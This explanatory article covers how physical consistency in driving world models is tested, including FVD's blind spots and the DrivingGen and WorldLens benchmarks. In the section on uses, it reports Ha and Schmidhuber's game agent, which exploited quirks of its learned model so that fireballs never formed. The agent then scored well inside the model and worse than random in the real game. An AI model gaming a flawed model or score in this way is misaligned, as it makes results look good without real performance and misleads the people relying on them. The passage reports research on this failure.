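# Physical consistency in driving world models: how it is tested and what the tests show

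## What does physical consistency mean for a driving world model?

A driving world model is a learned system that generates how a road scene will unfold, usually as video from the cameras of one car. Companies that develop self-driving cars use these models to produce footage of events that cameras rarely capture, and to test driving software without risking a real vehicle. The car whose cameras supply the view is called the ego vehicle, and the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians are called the other road users. A generated scene is physically consistent when it agrees with the geometry, the limits of motion and the cause-and-effect relations of real driving. It is visually plausible when it looks real to viewers or scores well on image-based metrics. A scene can have one of these properties without the other, and since late 2025 researchers have built a series of benchmarks to measure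 how often this happens.

### What goes in and what comes out

The usual formula for such a model, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives it, is a conditional probability:

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, c)$$

Here *o* stands for an observation, such as a camera frame. The model receives all observations up to time *t* and assigns probabilities to the next one. The letter *a* stands for the ego vehicle's actions, *c* for any other condition, such as a text description, a map or boxes that mark where other vehicles will be, and θ for the model's learned weights. Inputs other than past frames are called conditioning signals.

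The output is a distribution because the past rarely determines a single future. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), a model from the British company Wayve, generated several futures from one short clip in which the ego vehicle meets a white car. In one, the white car reverses to make room, and in another, the ego vehicle slows down and gives way. Since drivers do both, a physically consistent future has to be one that could have happened, but it need not match the recording.

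Driving world models generate frames with two techniques, often in combination. An autoregressive model turns each frame into discrete codes, called tokens, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text. GAIA-1 represents each frame with 576 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Its training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens, text, actions), which makes the real recording more probable under the model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance systems. During training, its network receives frames blended with noise and learns to predict the difference between the clean frame and the noise. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and takes 15 small steps along the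 predicted differences. GAIA-1 also uses a diffusion network, which turns its predicted tokens into smooth video.

Neither objective contains a term for mass, grip or collision. Any physics such a model learns comes from real footage, which obeys physics. For this reason *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), calls today's world models "conditional-distribution samplers" rather than solvers of physical evolution. A sampler cannot guarantee, for instance, that solid bodies do not pass through one another, whereas a conventional simulator can, because it computes each step from equations.

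How much physics the model must supply also depends on its inputs. In GAIA-1, the action consists of two numbers per time step, speed and curvature. In Goff and colleagues' system, a separate vehicle model converts a desired curvature and acceleration into a sequence of positions, allowing for effects such as delayed steering, and the world model only generates what the camera would record from those positions. If an engineer feeds either system a path that no tyre could follow, a model that follows its input exactly will show the car taking that path, and the fault lies in the input. Similarly, if the input includes boxes that fix every car's position in every frame, the boxes already determine whether two cars collide, but without them the model has to generate the other road users' reactions itself. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes how conditioning signals have expanded from text to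 3D boxes, detailed maps and camera geometry, while some newer autoregressive models give less direct control over individual road users.

### From a racing game to road tests in software

The modern line of work starts with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a top-down racing video game. Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and a memory of the past. A controller with only 867 parameters then drove using the outputs of both networks. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to count as solving the game. Without the predictive network, it wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632.

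Hu's Cambridge thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2022), applied the approach to urban driving scenes. GAIA-1, trained on 4,700 hours of London driving, followed a year later. *GAIA-2* (2025) added several cameras and control over the other road users. Wayve trained it on about 25 million video sequences, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). James (2025) reported in a trade magazine that its successor, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a model that generates lidar (laser range) data as well as images and is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. The newest systems are *HelloWorld* (2026), from September, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from November. The Xiaomi model generates up to 45 seconds of video from seven cameras.

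Claims about physics have accompanied these models from early on. Hu and colleagues wrote that GAIA-1 showed an understanding of 3D geometry and of causality in road users' decisions, and a year later the survey *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) credited it with counterfactual and causal reasoning. The evidence was a set of example videos. In the most striking one, the researchers force the ego vehicle to steer right, and an oncoming car manoeuvres to avoid a collision. The clip is equally consistent with a model that has captured why drivers swerve and one that has absorbed thousands of hours of driving in which oncoming cars hardly ever hit anything. James's report likewise attributes a more faithful representation of physics and causality to GAIA-3's greater size, but size is a reason to expect an improvement, not a measurement of one.

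### What the models are for, and what each use needs

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adopts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, which generate observations; simulators, which update a world state in response to actions; and planners, which choose among possible futures. Driving world models have uses in all three roles, and these uses differ a good deal in how much physics they need.

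Generating training data requires the least physical consistency. Waymo's model can generate a tornado, an elephant on the road or a truck facing the wrong way, scenes that a fleet almost never records. To train software that detects elephants, the generated elephant has to keep its shape and match its labeled position, but its running speed matters little. Physical consistency matters more when the footage trains software that predicts motion or chooses actions. A system that learns from clips in which cars stop as quickly on ice as on dry asphalt will leave too little stopping distance in winter.

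Simulation is more demanding because errors feed back into later inputs. In *HelloWorld*, the world model generates the current views from all cameras, and Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source driving model, uses them to predict the path for the next interval. The world model then generates what the cameras would record along that path, and the cycle repeats. This is called a closed loop because the driving system's choices change its next input. After a few rounds, both models are working outside the recorded drive, the driving model from generated images and the world model from its own earlier output. Small errors then compound, which is called drift.

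Physical consistency also requires the simulated car to move as commanded. Goff and colleagues commanded smooth sideways shifts of half a metre in 1,500 generated drives and measured the result with a separate network. On average, the car moved in the right direction but not far enough. A driving system trained or tested in such a simulator therefore sees slightly wrong results from its own steering. Goff and colleagues still trained a driving policy this way and deployed it in a real driver-assistance product, so a simulator can be useful with errors of that size.

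The most demanding use of a driving world model is to compare actions before the car takes one, for example by generating the future under braking and under a lane change and picking the better. The images can be crude as long as the model ranks the futures correctly. But any procedure that searches a model for the best action can choose one that looks best only because of an error in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber found this problem in a second game, where they trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside the learned model. In some runs the agent found movements that made the model's fireballs vanish as they formed. With the model's randomness turned almost off, its monsters never fired. Agents trained in that setting survived 2,086 time steps on average inside the model but 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random (210). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes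 such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." Adding randomness to the model helped, and at the best setting the agent survived 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the game.

A stretch of play without fireballs is possible in the real game, so a single episode in which the monsters never fired might contain nothing wrong. The error was that the model never generated fireballs, and checking clips one at a time cannot find a fault of that kind.

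### A car that brakes on ice

One small calculation makes the gap between plausible and possible concrete. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a flat road, and its driver brakes as hard as the tyres allow. The friction coefficient μ, a number for tyre grip, multiplied by gravitational acceleration g (9.81 m/s²), gives the greatest possible deceleration. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* covers v²/(2a) before it stops, so the shortest possible stopping distance is

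d = v²/(2μg).

On dry asphalt, with μ = 0.8, the car stops in about 14 m and just under 2 seconds. On ice, with μ = 0.2, it needs about 57 m and 7.6 seconds. A five-second clip of the stop on ice should therefore end with the car about 50 m from where it began braking, still moving at about 5 m/s.

Suppose a world model generates both scenes, and in both the car stops after 14 m. The ice glistens, the car's nose dips and the brake lights reflect off the surface, so a viewer may find both clips flawless. But in the icy one, the car's deceleration is four times greater than the tyres could produce.

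The formula gives a minimum stopping distance, so it can only rule out stops that are too short. A car can take 60 m to stop on dry asphalt without violating physics, since its driver may have braked gently. But suppose the model receives an instruction to brake fully and shows a 60 m stop on both surfaces. Each clip alone shows a possible motion, and only comparing them reveals that the road's grip did not affect the stopping distance.

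To apply the formula, a tester needs the car's speed in metres per second and a value for μ. A conventional simulator would report both, but most world models do not. Of the 163 papers in Wang and colleagues' survey that present a working system, six present one that lets users query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. In nearly every other case, the tester has to estimate the motion from the pixels, which introduces errors.

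### Five levels of consistency

A generated clip of the braking car could be physically wrong in ways other than the car stopping too soon. The table separates five levels of physical consistency and shows how the clip could fail at each.

| Level | What must hold | A failure in the braking scene |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Objects go on existing, and stay the same objects, unless something removes them | A parked van disappears while a passing lorry hides it |
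| Geometry | Every frame and every camera shows the same three-dimensional scene | The distance between two lamp posts grows as the car approaches |
| Feasible motion | Speed, acceleration and turning stay within what tyres and steering allow | The car stops in 14 m on ice |
| Interaction | Road users affect one another as solid bodies with drivers who react | The car behind passes through the stopped car |
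| Response to causes | A change in one cause alters what depends on it and nothing else | Ice replaces dry asphalt and the stop stays the same, or the parked van changes colour |

Most of these failures have appeared in practice. Wang and colleagues list objects that appear or vanish without cause, geometry that drifts over long generations, collisions that defy physical intuition, and identical actions that produce different visual results at different times.

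Tests lower in the table require more information. One video is enough to notice that a van has disappeared. Testing geometry also requires an estimate of the camera's position in each frame, and testing feasible motion requires distances in metres and a rough idea of the road's grip. To test interaction, the tester has to track several vehicles at once. The response to causes can't be tested with a single video, because a response is a difference between at least two futures. However, a model that passes a later level can fail an earlier one. It could get the stopping distances right on both surfaces and still make the parked van disappear. Whether that matters depends on the use. The van is essential in training data for a detector, but almost irrelevant to the choice between braking and steering if it is parked well clear of the lane.

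### Observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual

The bottom row of the table relies on a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) summarises it as seeing, doing and imagining.

Observing means asking what tends to go with what. For example, one can ask how far cars travel before they stop in recorded drives on icy roads. The distance may be surprisingly short, because careful drivers slow down on ice. A driver who brakes from 7.5 m/s on ice (μ = 0.2) needs the same 14 m as one who brakes from 15 m/s on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), because both v² and the grip are four times smaller. A model trained on such footage could learn that cars stop in about 14 m on either surface. That is true of its data, but the model would badly underestimate the stopping distance of a car that meets ice at 15 m/s.

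Intervening means changing one cause and holding the rest of the scene fixed. For example, the same car brakes fully from the same 15 m/s, but on ice instead of dry asphalt. The correct braking distance is now 57 m, regardless of how drivers usually behave on ice.

A counterfactual concerns one episode that actually took place. For example, a car braked from 15 m/s on a dry road and stopped 3 m short of a stationary lorry, and we want to know what would have happened on ice. To answer, we keep the other facts of the episode, such as where the lorry stood and when the driver braked, and change only the grip. The car would have hit the lorry at about 12.5 m/s. Pearl's formal account of such questions adds the step of inferring the hidden circumstances of the episode from the recording.

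Developers want answers of the last two kinds. Waymo offers its model for "what if" questions, such as whether its driving system could safely have kept going instead of yielding. Such questions are hard to answer because other people would have acted differently too. If the ego vehicle swerves towards a neighbouring car, the other driver may brake or sound the horn, but a replay of the recording shows that driver carrying on as before. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem and cite it as a weakness of simulators that only shift the camera within recorded footage.

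Their own world model has a related limit. To keep its generated drives on a sensible course, they give it several frames from the end of the recorded clip as a target. In one of their examples, a traffic light turns green in the generated video because the target frames require it. The sequence looks normal, but the target frames, which come later, caused the light to change, so a tester could not use the model to learn what the car would do at a light that stayed red.

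### Recorded drives and simulators

Any test of these properties needs something to compare the generated video with, and three sources recur in the literature.

CarSim is a commercial program that computes how a vehicle with a given mass, suspension and tyres responds to steering, throttle and brakes. Like the stopping-distance formula, it can supply a reference for how the braking car should move on either surface, but it models a complete car instead of an idealised one. It was not designed to produce realistic camera footage.

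CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that renders towns with traffic, weather and pedestrians. A researcher can run the same scene twice with a single change to get the matched pair that an intervention requires. Hu used CARLA to test a learned driving model in a town and in weather absent from its training data. But CARLA's images look computer-generated, so a world model trained on real video may do badly on them for reasons unrelated to physics.

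nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 real drives of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, lidar and radar, and with boxes drawn around the other road users. Its footage is real, and each drive happened only once: no recording shows the same car braking at the same spot on a different surface. Researchers mostly use it to measure resemblance. For *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, whose purpose is closed-loop testing of driving software, the comparison with rival models on nuScenes uses two scores of how close generated footage comes to real footage, one for single images and one, the Fréchet video distance, for video.

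## Why do scores for visual realism miss broken physics?

The Fréchet video distance (FVD), one of the most common scores for generated driving video, compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A good FVD does not guarantee physical consistency, which is a property of single videos or of the link between an action and its result. Other scores compare the frames of one video with each other, but a video in which nothing moves scores very well on them.

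### How the Fréchet video distance works

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced FVD as the video counterpart of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for single images. To compute it, a tester runs every real and every generated clip through I3D, a neural network that classifies human actions in YouTube videos. For each clip, the network's last layer outputs 400 numbers, one per type of action, and these are the clip's features. The tester calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features, once for the real clips (r) and once for the generated ones (g), and inserts them into the formula

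$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real clips have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and the generated ones 12 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The part with the means grows when the average generated clip differs from the average real one. The rest grows when the generated clips vary too little or too much, for example because a model shows nothing but motorways. Lower is better.

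Driving researchers had good reasons to adopt FVD. Older measures compare each generated frame with the recorded frame at the same moment, which penalises a model for showing a different but equally possible future. FVD doesn't require this matching, as *GeoSCope* (2026), a driving paper from November, notes when reporting it alongside frame-by-frame errors. FVD also matched human judgments better than the older measures did. When Unterthiner and colleagues compared models with almost identical scores on one frame-by-frame measure, the model with the better FVD was also the one human raters preferred in 81% of comparisons. The raters agreed with each other 84% of the time.

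A single number on a shared dataset also makes ranking easy. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) compares driving models on nuScenes by FID and FVD. DriveDreamer has an FVD of 452.0, Vista 89.4, DrivingWorld 90.9 and MiLA 14.9, although the models generate video at different resolutions. Small gaps in such a list mean little. In Unterthiner and colleagues' tests, raters agreed with FVD barely more often than chance when two models scored less than 50 points apart. Those tests used short clips of a robot arm and models with scores of 200 and above, so the threshold may be different for driving.

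FVD also depends on the number of clips. In *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024), it took 4,350 clips of human actions for FVD to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. With fewer clips than features, the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that some combinations of features do not vary in the sample. The paper's alternative, JEDi, uses a different network and distance formula and settled after 700 clips. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports JEDi alongside FID and FVD.

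### Exchanging "brake" and "accelerate"

FVD does not measure whether each video follows its command. Suppose a tester gives a world model 100 street scenes and asks for two futures of each, one in which the ego vehicle brakes and one in which it accelerates, and the model gets all 200 right. If the two videos in every pair are then swapped, the car speeds up at each command to brake and slows down at each command to accelerate. Every response is now wrong, and a planner that relied on this model would choose the opposite of the action it needed. But the FVD does not change, because the set of 200 videos is the same and so its features have the same mean and covariance.

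In the notation of probability, FVD compares real videos with the pooled distribution

$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

where *x* is a video and *c* the command. What the car does in response to a command is in p(x | c), and many different sets of responses add up to the same pool.

A better network for extracting features would not help, because the exchange leaves the pool unchanged whatever features are used. Unterthiner and colleagues point out that FVD can detect a future that does not follow from its past if each clip includes the starting frames. That does not help here, because both videos in a pair begin with the same frames.

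Including the command in the comparison does help. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019), a paper on image generators, proposes a Fréchet joint distance, which applies the same formula to each output's features combined with a numerical code for its condition. As a toy case, suppose the only feature is the car's change in speed, +5 m/s or −5 m/s, and the code is +α for "accelerate" and −α for "brake". The feature and the code always have the same sign in the correct set and opposite signs after the exchange. The ordinary distance between the two sets is 0, while the joint distance is 4α² for α up to 5 and stays at 100 for larger values. The joint distance therefore detects the fault, but how heavily the fault counts depends on the scale the tester picks for the code.

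*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) states that FID ignores whether an image matches the input it was generated from, and *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021) offers a variant that catches realistic outputs unrelated to their inputs. *GeoSCope* uses a separate score. It recovers the camera's path from the generated video and measures its distance from the commanded path, after shifting, rotating and rescaling the recovered path to fit. The rescaling is necessary because video from one camera does not determine absolute scale, but it also means that a car that covers half the commanded distance at every moment can get a perfect score.

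### Appearance counts for more than motion

I3D's features also weaken FVD, which can rise only slightly when a video flickers. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two sets of damaged real videos. They applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a clip in one set, and a new warp or blur to each frame in the other, which made the clips flicker. Single frames looked equally bad in both sets, and FID barely differed. FVD was 16.8% higher for the flickering set on clips of human actions, but only 3.6% higher on clips of faces.

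Ge and colleagues then removed motion altogether. For each of several video generators, they produced 16,384 clips, replaced every clip with its first frame repeated 16 times, and searched for the set of 2,048 frozen clips with the lowest FVD. For one generator of time-lapse skies, the frozen set scored 115.6, better than the same generator's moving videos at 157.1. On human actions, the frozen set scored worse than the moving videos (716.0 against 562.4), so FVD is somewhat sensitive to motion. They trace the weakness to what I3D learned, since a network can classify "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone. They also warn that I3D's features may mean little for first-person footage of riding and cycling, which is close to what a car's front camera records.

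Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. For videos that flicker because the blur changes from frame to frame, the ten directions most closely tied to appearance accounted for 66% of the I3D distance, and the ten most closely tied to flicker accounted for 27%. The two groups overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%. With VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned from unlabelled video, the appearance directions accounted for 18% and the flicker directions for 61%.

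Changing the network makes FVD more sensitive to flicker, but videos can have other temporal faults without flickering. For example, a car might stop in 14 m on ice, or drive past the same row of houses every few seconds. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found FVD "essentially blind to unrealistic repetition" and most useful for comparing slight variants of one model.

### Similar frames and still videos

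Another family of scores needs no real videos. A network converts each frame *t* into a list of features f_t, and the tester measures how similar these lists are across the video. The usual measure is the cosine, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A common version, which *WorldArena* (2026) uses as its starting point, averages the similarity to the first frame and to the previous one:

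$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\cos(f_t, f_1) + \cos(f_t, f_{t-1})}{2}$$

The score drops when a car changes colour or a building merges with its neighbour, but also when the camera drives past things. A video of identical frames gets the highest possible score, because the cosine similarity between any two frames is 1. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of video tests, therefore adds a separate score for the amount of motion.

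In *TSD* (2026), freezing each of 240 generated clips at its first frame raised the score for a consistent subject from 0.954 to 1.000 and the score for a consistent background from 0.964 to 1.000. The scores for flicker and smoothness rose too. Shuffling the frames into random order raised the motion score from 0.69 to 0.97, because that score measures how much changes, not whether the change makes sense.

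In the braking example from the previous section, a frame-similarity score will tend to be higher for the car that stops impossibly fast on ice than for the car that brakes correctly. In a five-second clip, the first car stands still for the last three seconds, and its frames hardly change, while the second car is still moving when the clip ends.

*WorldArena* multiplies the similarity by a factor that falls towards zero as a video's motion drops below a threshold. This removes the advantage of still video, but it would also penalise a video of a car correctly waiting at a red light.

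### DrivingGen: several scores for the same video

*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao et al., ICLR 2026) is a benchmark that addresses these problems by scoring paths as well as images. It has 400 samples, each with a front-camera image and a text description of what happens next, split equally between two tracks. The open-domain track uses internet footage from around the world. Snow appears in 13.1% of its clips and fog in 12.6%, whereas over 80% of the nuScenes validation data shows normal daytime weather. The ego-conditioned track draws on five driving datasets from Europe, China, Japan and the United States, and also supplies the path that the ego vehicle should follow.

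Fourteen models generated 100 frames per sample. Seven are general video generators (including the commercial Kling 2.1 and Gen-3 Alpha Turbo), two are models for robotics and other physical tasks, and five are driving world models.

To score motion, Zhou and colleagues first have to recover the path from the pixels:

1. Software finds distinctive points in a frame, such as the corner of a window, and a depth network estimates how many metres away each one is. This gives the points positions in three dimensions.
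2. The software finds the same points in the next frame and calculates the camera position and rotation from which they would appear where they do.
3. It repeats the calculation on random subsets of points and keeps the answer that most points support, which discards false matches and points on moving cars.

Chaining these steps gives the ego vehicle's path, from which the benchmark calculates several scores. The Fréchet trajectory distance (FTD) applies the FVD formula to paths instead of videos, using features from a network that predicts how road users will move. A trajectory quality score combines comfort, speed and curvature. The comfort score falls as the peak values of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), sideways acceleration and turning rate increase. The speed score is low for cars that barely move. The curvature score is 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the root-mean-square curvature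 of the path, so it falls as bends get tighter.

Trajectory consistency measures how steady the speed *v* and the acceleration *a* are:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\mathrm{std}(v)/\mathrm{mean}(v)} + e^{-\mathrm{std}(a)/\mathrm{mean}(|a|)}\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues adjust their measure of similarity between frames for motion. They estimate how far the picture shifts between frames and drop more frames from slow videos. At ten frames a second, a car at 15 m/s advances 1.5 m per frame and a car at 3 m/s advances 0.3 m. Keeping every fifth frame of the slower video makes the steps equal. For a separate score, they track each road user visible in the first frame and compare only the image region around it.

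Finally, the benchmark tests for objects that vanish. When a road user disappears, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) receives the first and last frames in which the road user is visible and the first frame after it disappears. The model classifies the disappearance as natural, for instance because another vehicle blocks the view, or unnatural. The score is the share of videos without an unnatural disappearance.

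### Where the scores come apart

The table shows the scores Zhou and colleagues report for six of the fourteen models on the open-domain track. Lower is better for FVD and FTD, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Model | FVD | FTD | Video consistency | Road-user consistency | No unnatural disappearance | Trajectory consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 (general) | 693 | 27 | 0.895 | 0.798 | 0.944 | 0.538 |
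| Wan2.2 (general) | 609 | 64 | 0.888 | 0.751 | 0.913 | 0.464 |
| CogVideoX (general) | 621 | 237 | 0.821 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.295 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (physical) | 524 | 83 | 0.860 | 0.591 | 0.866 | 0.400 |
| Vista (driving) | 676 | 55 | 0.857 | 0.636 | 0.821 | 0.404 |
| VaViM (driving) | 1447 | 449 | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.975 | 0.091 |

Cosmos-Predict2 has the best FVD of the fourteen models but is second-worst at keeping other road users consistent. CogVideoX has the third-best FVD but the worst score for disappearances. In almost a quarter of its videos, the vision-language model judged that something had vanished without an acceptable cause.

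VaViM has the highest video consistency and the fewest unnatural disappearances, but the worst FVD, FTD and trajectory consistency. This may be because its car barely moves. The formula for trajectory consistency divides by the mean speed, so when that speed is close to zero, even small errors in the recovered path make the speed look erratic. Objects also have little opportunity to vanish in a nearly still video. If this explanation is right, the adjustment for motion, which drops frames, has not fully removed the advantage of still video. It cannot remove it for a completely frozen clip, because the remaining frames are still identical.

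The ego-conditioned track contains a milder, real version of swapping "brake" and "accelerate". HunyuanVideo has the best FTD on this track, so its paths as a set look most like real ones. But its average displacement error, the mean distance between the generated path and the requested one, is the third worst at 33.8 m. Vista has the lowest error at 19.7 m, which is still more than four car lengths. The comparison isn't entirely fair to general video generators, because the path is an optional input and a model that accepts only an image and text has to infer it from the description.

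Zhou and colleagues conclude that no model combines visual realism with accurate motion. Later benchmarks support this conclusion. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *WorldLens* that generated worlds often look convincing but fail physically. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *VehDyn* that visual scores correlated only weakly with realistic vehicle dynamics in twelve models.

### Does smooth motion mean correct motion?

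Trajectory consistency is high for steady driving. In ordinary traffic, unsteady motion is often a sign of a faulty video, but in an emergency, steady motion often is. In a five-second clip, the correct full stop from 15 m/s on dry asphalt scores about 0.24, while a car that ignores the command and merely slows from 15 to 14 m/s at a constant rate scores 0.99. The impossible 14 m stop on ice also scores 0.24, because the formula has no term for grip. This matters for a benchmark whose scenes include pedestrians at crossings and cars that cut in, where sudden braking may be the right response.

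The curvature score has a similar gap. A steady bend with a 20 m radius scores 0.95 at any speed. At 5 m/s it is an easy turn, but at 30 m/s it would take a sideways acceleration of 45 m/s², almost six times what dry asphalt allows. The comfort score does fall as sideways acceleration rises, but only gradually, with no threshold at the limit of grip.

The software can also report a wrong path when the car in the video moved correctly, because blur or repeated textures can make it lose track of the points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that large path errors can come from failed reconstruction as well as from wrong motion. They still count the failures, because the worst videos fail most often and leaving them out would make the worst models look better than they are. When the software loses the camera, they continue the path at constant velocity and add small random changes to the camera's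 orientation so that the result does not look too perfect.

In a trial on 20 videos from Vista, this repair raised the number of usable paths from 17 to 20, while the average path error rose from 15.2 to 16.8 m. Since the videos were generated, their true paths are unknown, and the trial cannot separate the software's error from Vista's. The repair may also improve some scores undeservedly, because changing orientation alone leaves the speed constant, and the speed half of trajectory consistency rates constant speed highest.

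The disappearance test would miss the parked van that disappears behind a passing lorry. In the frame right after the van disappears, the lorry is in front of where the van was, so "natural" is the correct answer for those three frames. The test includes no later frame in which the van should be visible again.

To check the whole design, Zhou and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two videos and calculated how often each model won. They then correlated these win rates with the models' scores for distribution, quality and consistency, each measured once for video and once for paths. They report a close match, though the path scores agreed less well, which they attribute to noisy reconstruction. The check did not cover disappearances or path errors. It also shows only that the scores agree with human preferences, and people may prefer videos that break the laws of physics.

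Zhou and colleagues acknowledge further limits of their benchmark. Its 400 samples cannot cover rare events, and it includes no closed-loop tests. It also has no counterfactual tests, because its footage is real.

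## Does the generated scene keep one shape in three dimensions?

A world model can generate many possible futures, but each one must be consistent in three dimensions. A house must keep its shape as the ego vehicle drives past it, and a van that two cameras see at the same moment must be in one place. Testers can check this without knowing what really happened next on that street. WorldLens, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, runs such checks on driving world models and also tests whether other software can use the generated scenes.

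### Parallax and overlapping cameras

If a forward-facing camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears 1,000 · X/Z pixels from the centre of the image. A lamp post 2 m to the side and 10 m ahead appears at 200 pixels, and so does the corner of a house 8 m to the side and 40 m ahead. If the car drives 1 m forward, the lamp post moves to 222 pixels but the corner moves only to 205. If the corner also moves to 222 in the generated video, no single camera motion explains both, so the house must have moved or changed shape.

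*Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for geometric inconsistency in generated video. The method masks everything that moves by itself and sorts the static background into layers by estimated depth. For each layer, it calculates how the camera must have moved between two frames. In a solid scene, these estimates agree. The score rises when they differ from each other or from the camera's overall motion, and when the estimated depth jumps.

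Real streets obey geometry exactly, but real nuScenes drives still scored an error of 0.061 because the test's instruments are imperfect. This is the test's measurement floor. Of ten general video generators, the best (Cosmos) scored 0.072 and the worst (Latte) 0.323. Dou and colleagues also distorted the nuScenes data to check that the score responds to geometry. A wavy warp raised it to 0.098, and a vertical squeeze of the tracked points raised it to 0.240. FVD does not capture such faults. It ranked Latte ahead of another generator, Hotshot (801 against 908), although Hotshot's geometric error was about a third of Latte's.

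The score for real footage depends on the method. The same nuScenes footage scored 0.163 when Dou and colleagues divided the background with a plain grid instead of depth layers. The gap of 0.011 between Cosmos and real driving is therefore too small to mean much, but Latte's gap is not. Also, because of the mask, a car that melts into another shape does not worsen the video's score.

This kind of test needs a camera that changes position, because a camera that only turns produces no parallax. *Illusion or Integrity?* (2026) therefore proposes a test that first checks whether the camera changed position and then applies the geometric model that fits.

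WorldLens also tests consistency across cameras, using a network that matches points between neighbouring views and gives each match a confidence. On real nuScenes recordings, the network finds 571 matches on average, with a mean confidence of 0.54. On the output of DiST-4D, the best of six driving world models, it finds 390, with a confidence of 0.46. The number of matches also depends on texture, since even perfectly aligned views of a blank wall have few points to match. The score therefore partly measures sharpness.

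Liang and colleagues estimate a depth map for every frame and measure how much a network's description of the map changes from one frame to the next. Real drives score 14.3 and generated ones between 17.7 and 24.2, where lower is better. A frozen clip would score 0, better than real footage, so this measure favours still video, as the frame-similarity scores do.

### Rebuilding the scene from the video

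Comparisons between neighbouring frames can miss a fault that builds up slowly. The reconstruction test instead fits one scene to all frames at once. WorldLens does it in four steps:

1. The software represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. The blobs of the background stay still, and those of the vehicles move with them.
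2. It renders the blobs from the camera positions of the video, compares the result with the generated frames, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this 30,000 times.
3. It renders the finished scene from the same positions again. Whatever difference remains is the part of the video that the fitted scene could not explain.
4. It renders the scene along paths that the world model never generated, such as one that runs 1 m to the left or right of the original.

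Step 4 reveals faults that step 3 can miss. Suppose a generated lamp post shifts between frames in a way a solid post would not. The software can still match each frame by placing a blob in mid-air, close to the camera, where it covers the right pixels in that frame only. Seen from one metre to the side, the blob no longer lines up with the post and appears as floating debris. MagicDrive and DreamForge, two of the older models in WorldLens, produced a lot of this debris, while OpenDWM and DiST-4D produced little.

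Liang and colleagues also compare depth in the rebuilt scene with depth in a scene rebuilt from the real recording:

$$\mathrm{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \frac{|\hat D(p) - D(p)|}{D(p)}$$

Here D̂ is the depth at pixel *p* in the generated scene, D the depth in the real one, and N the number of pixels that show road or vehicles. DriveDreamer-2 has the lowest error (0.073) and MagicDrive the highest (0.115). For a car 20 m away, these errors correspond to about 1.5 m and 2.3 m. Unlike the other checks, this one needs a recording. It works because the models receive the scene's recorded layout as input.

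DriveDreamer-2 has the best depth but the worst image quality along the new paths, with an image quality score of 36.1% compared with 43.1% for DiST-4D. A neural network computes this score from single images, so blur lowers it even when the geometry is correct.

A reconstruction can hide a generator's errors by treating them as motion. In *GeoT2V-Bench*, Fan and Favaro (2026) reconstructed 3,840 generated clips that were supposed to show static scenes. They first fitted blobs that were free to move, then fixed each blob at its median position over time and rendered the scene again. If the free blobs reproduce the video and the fixed ones do not, the video does not show one static scene.

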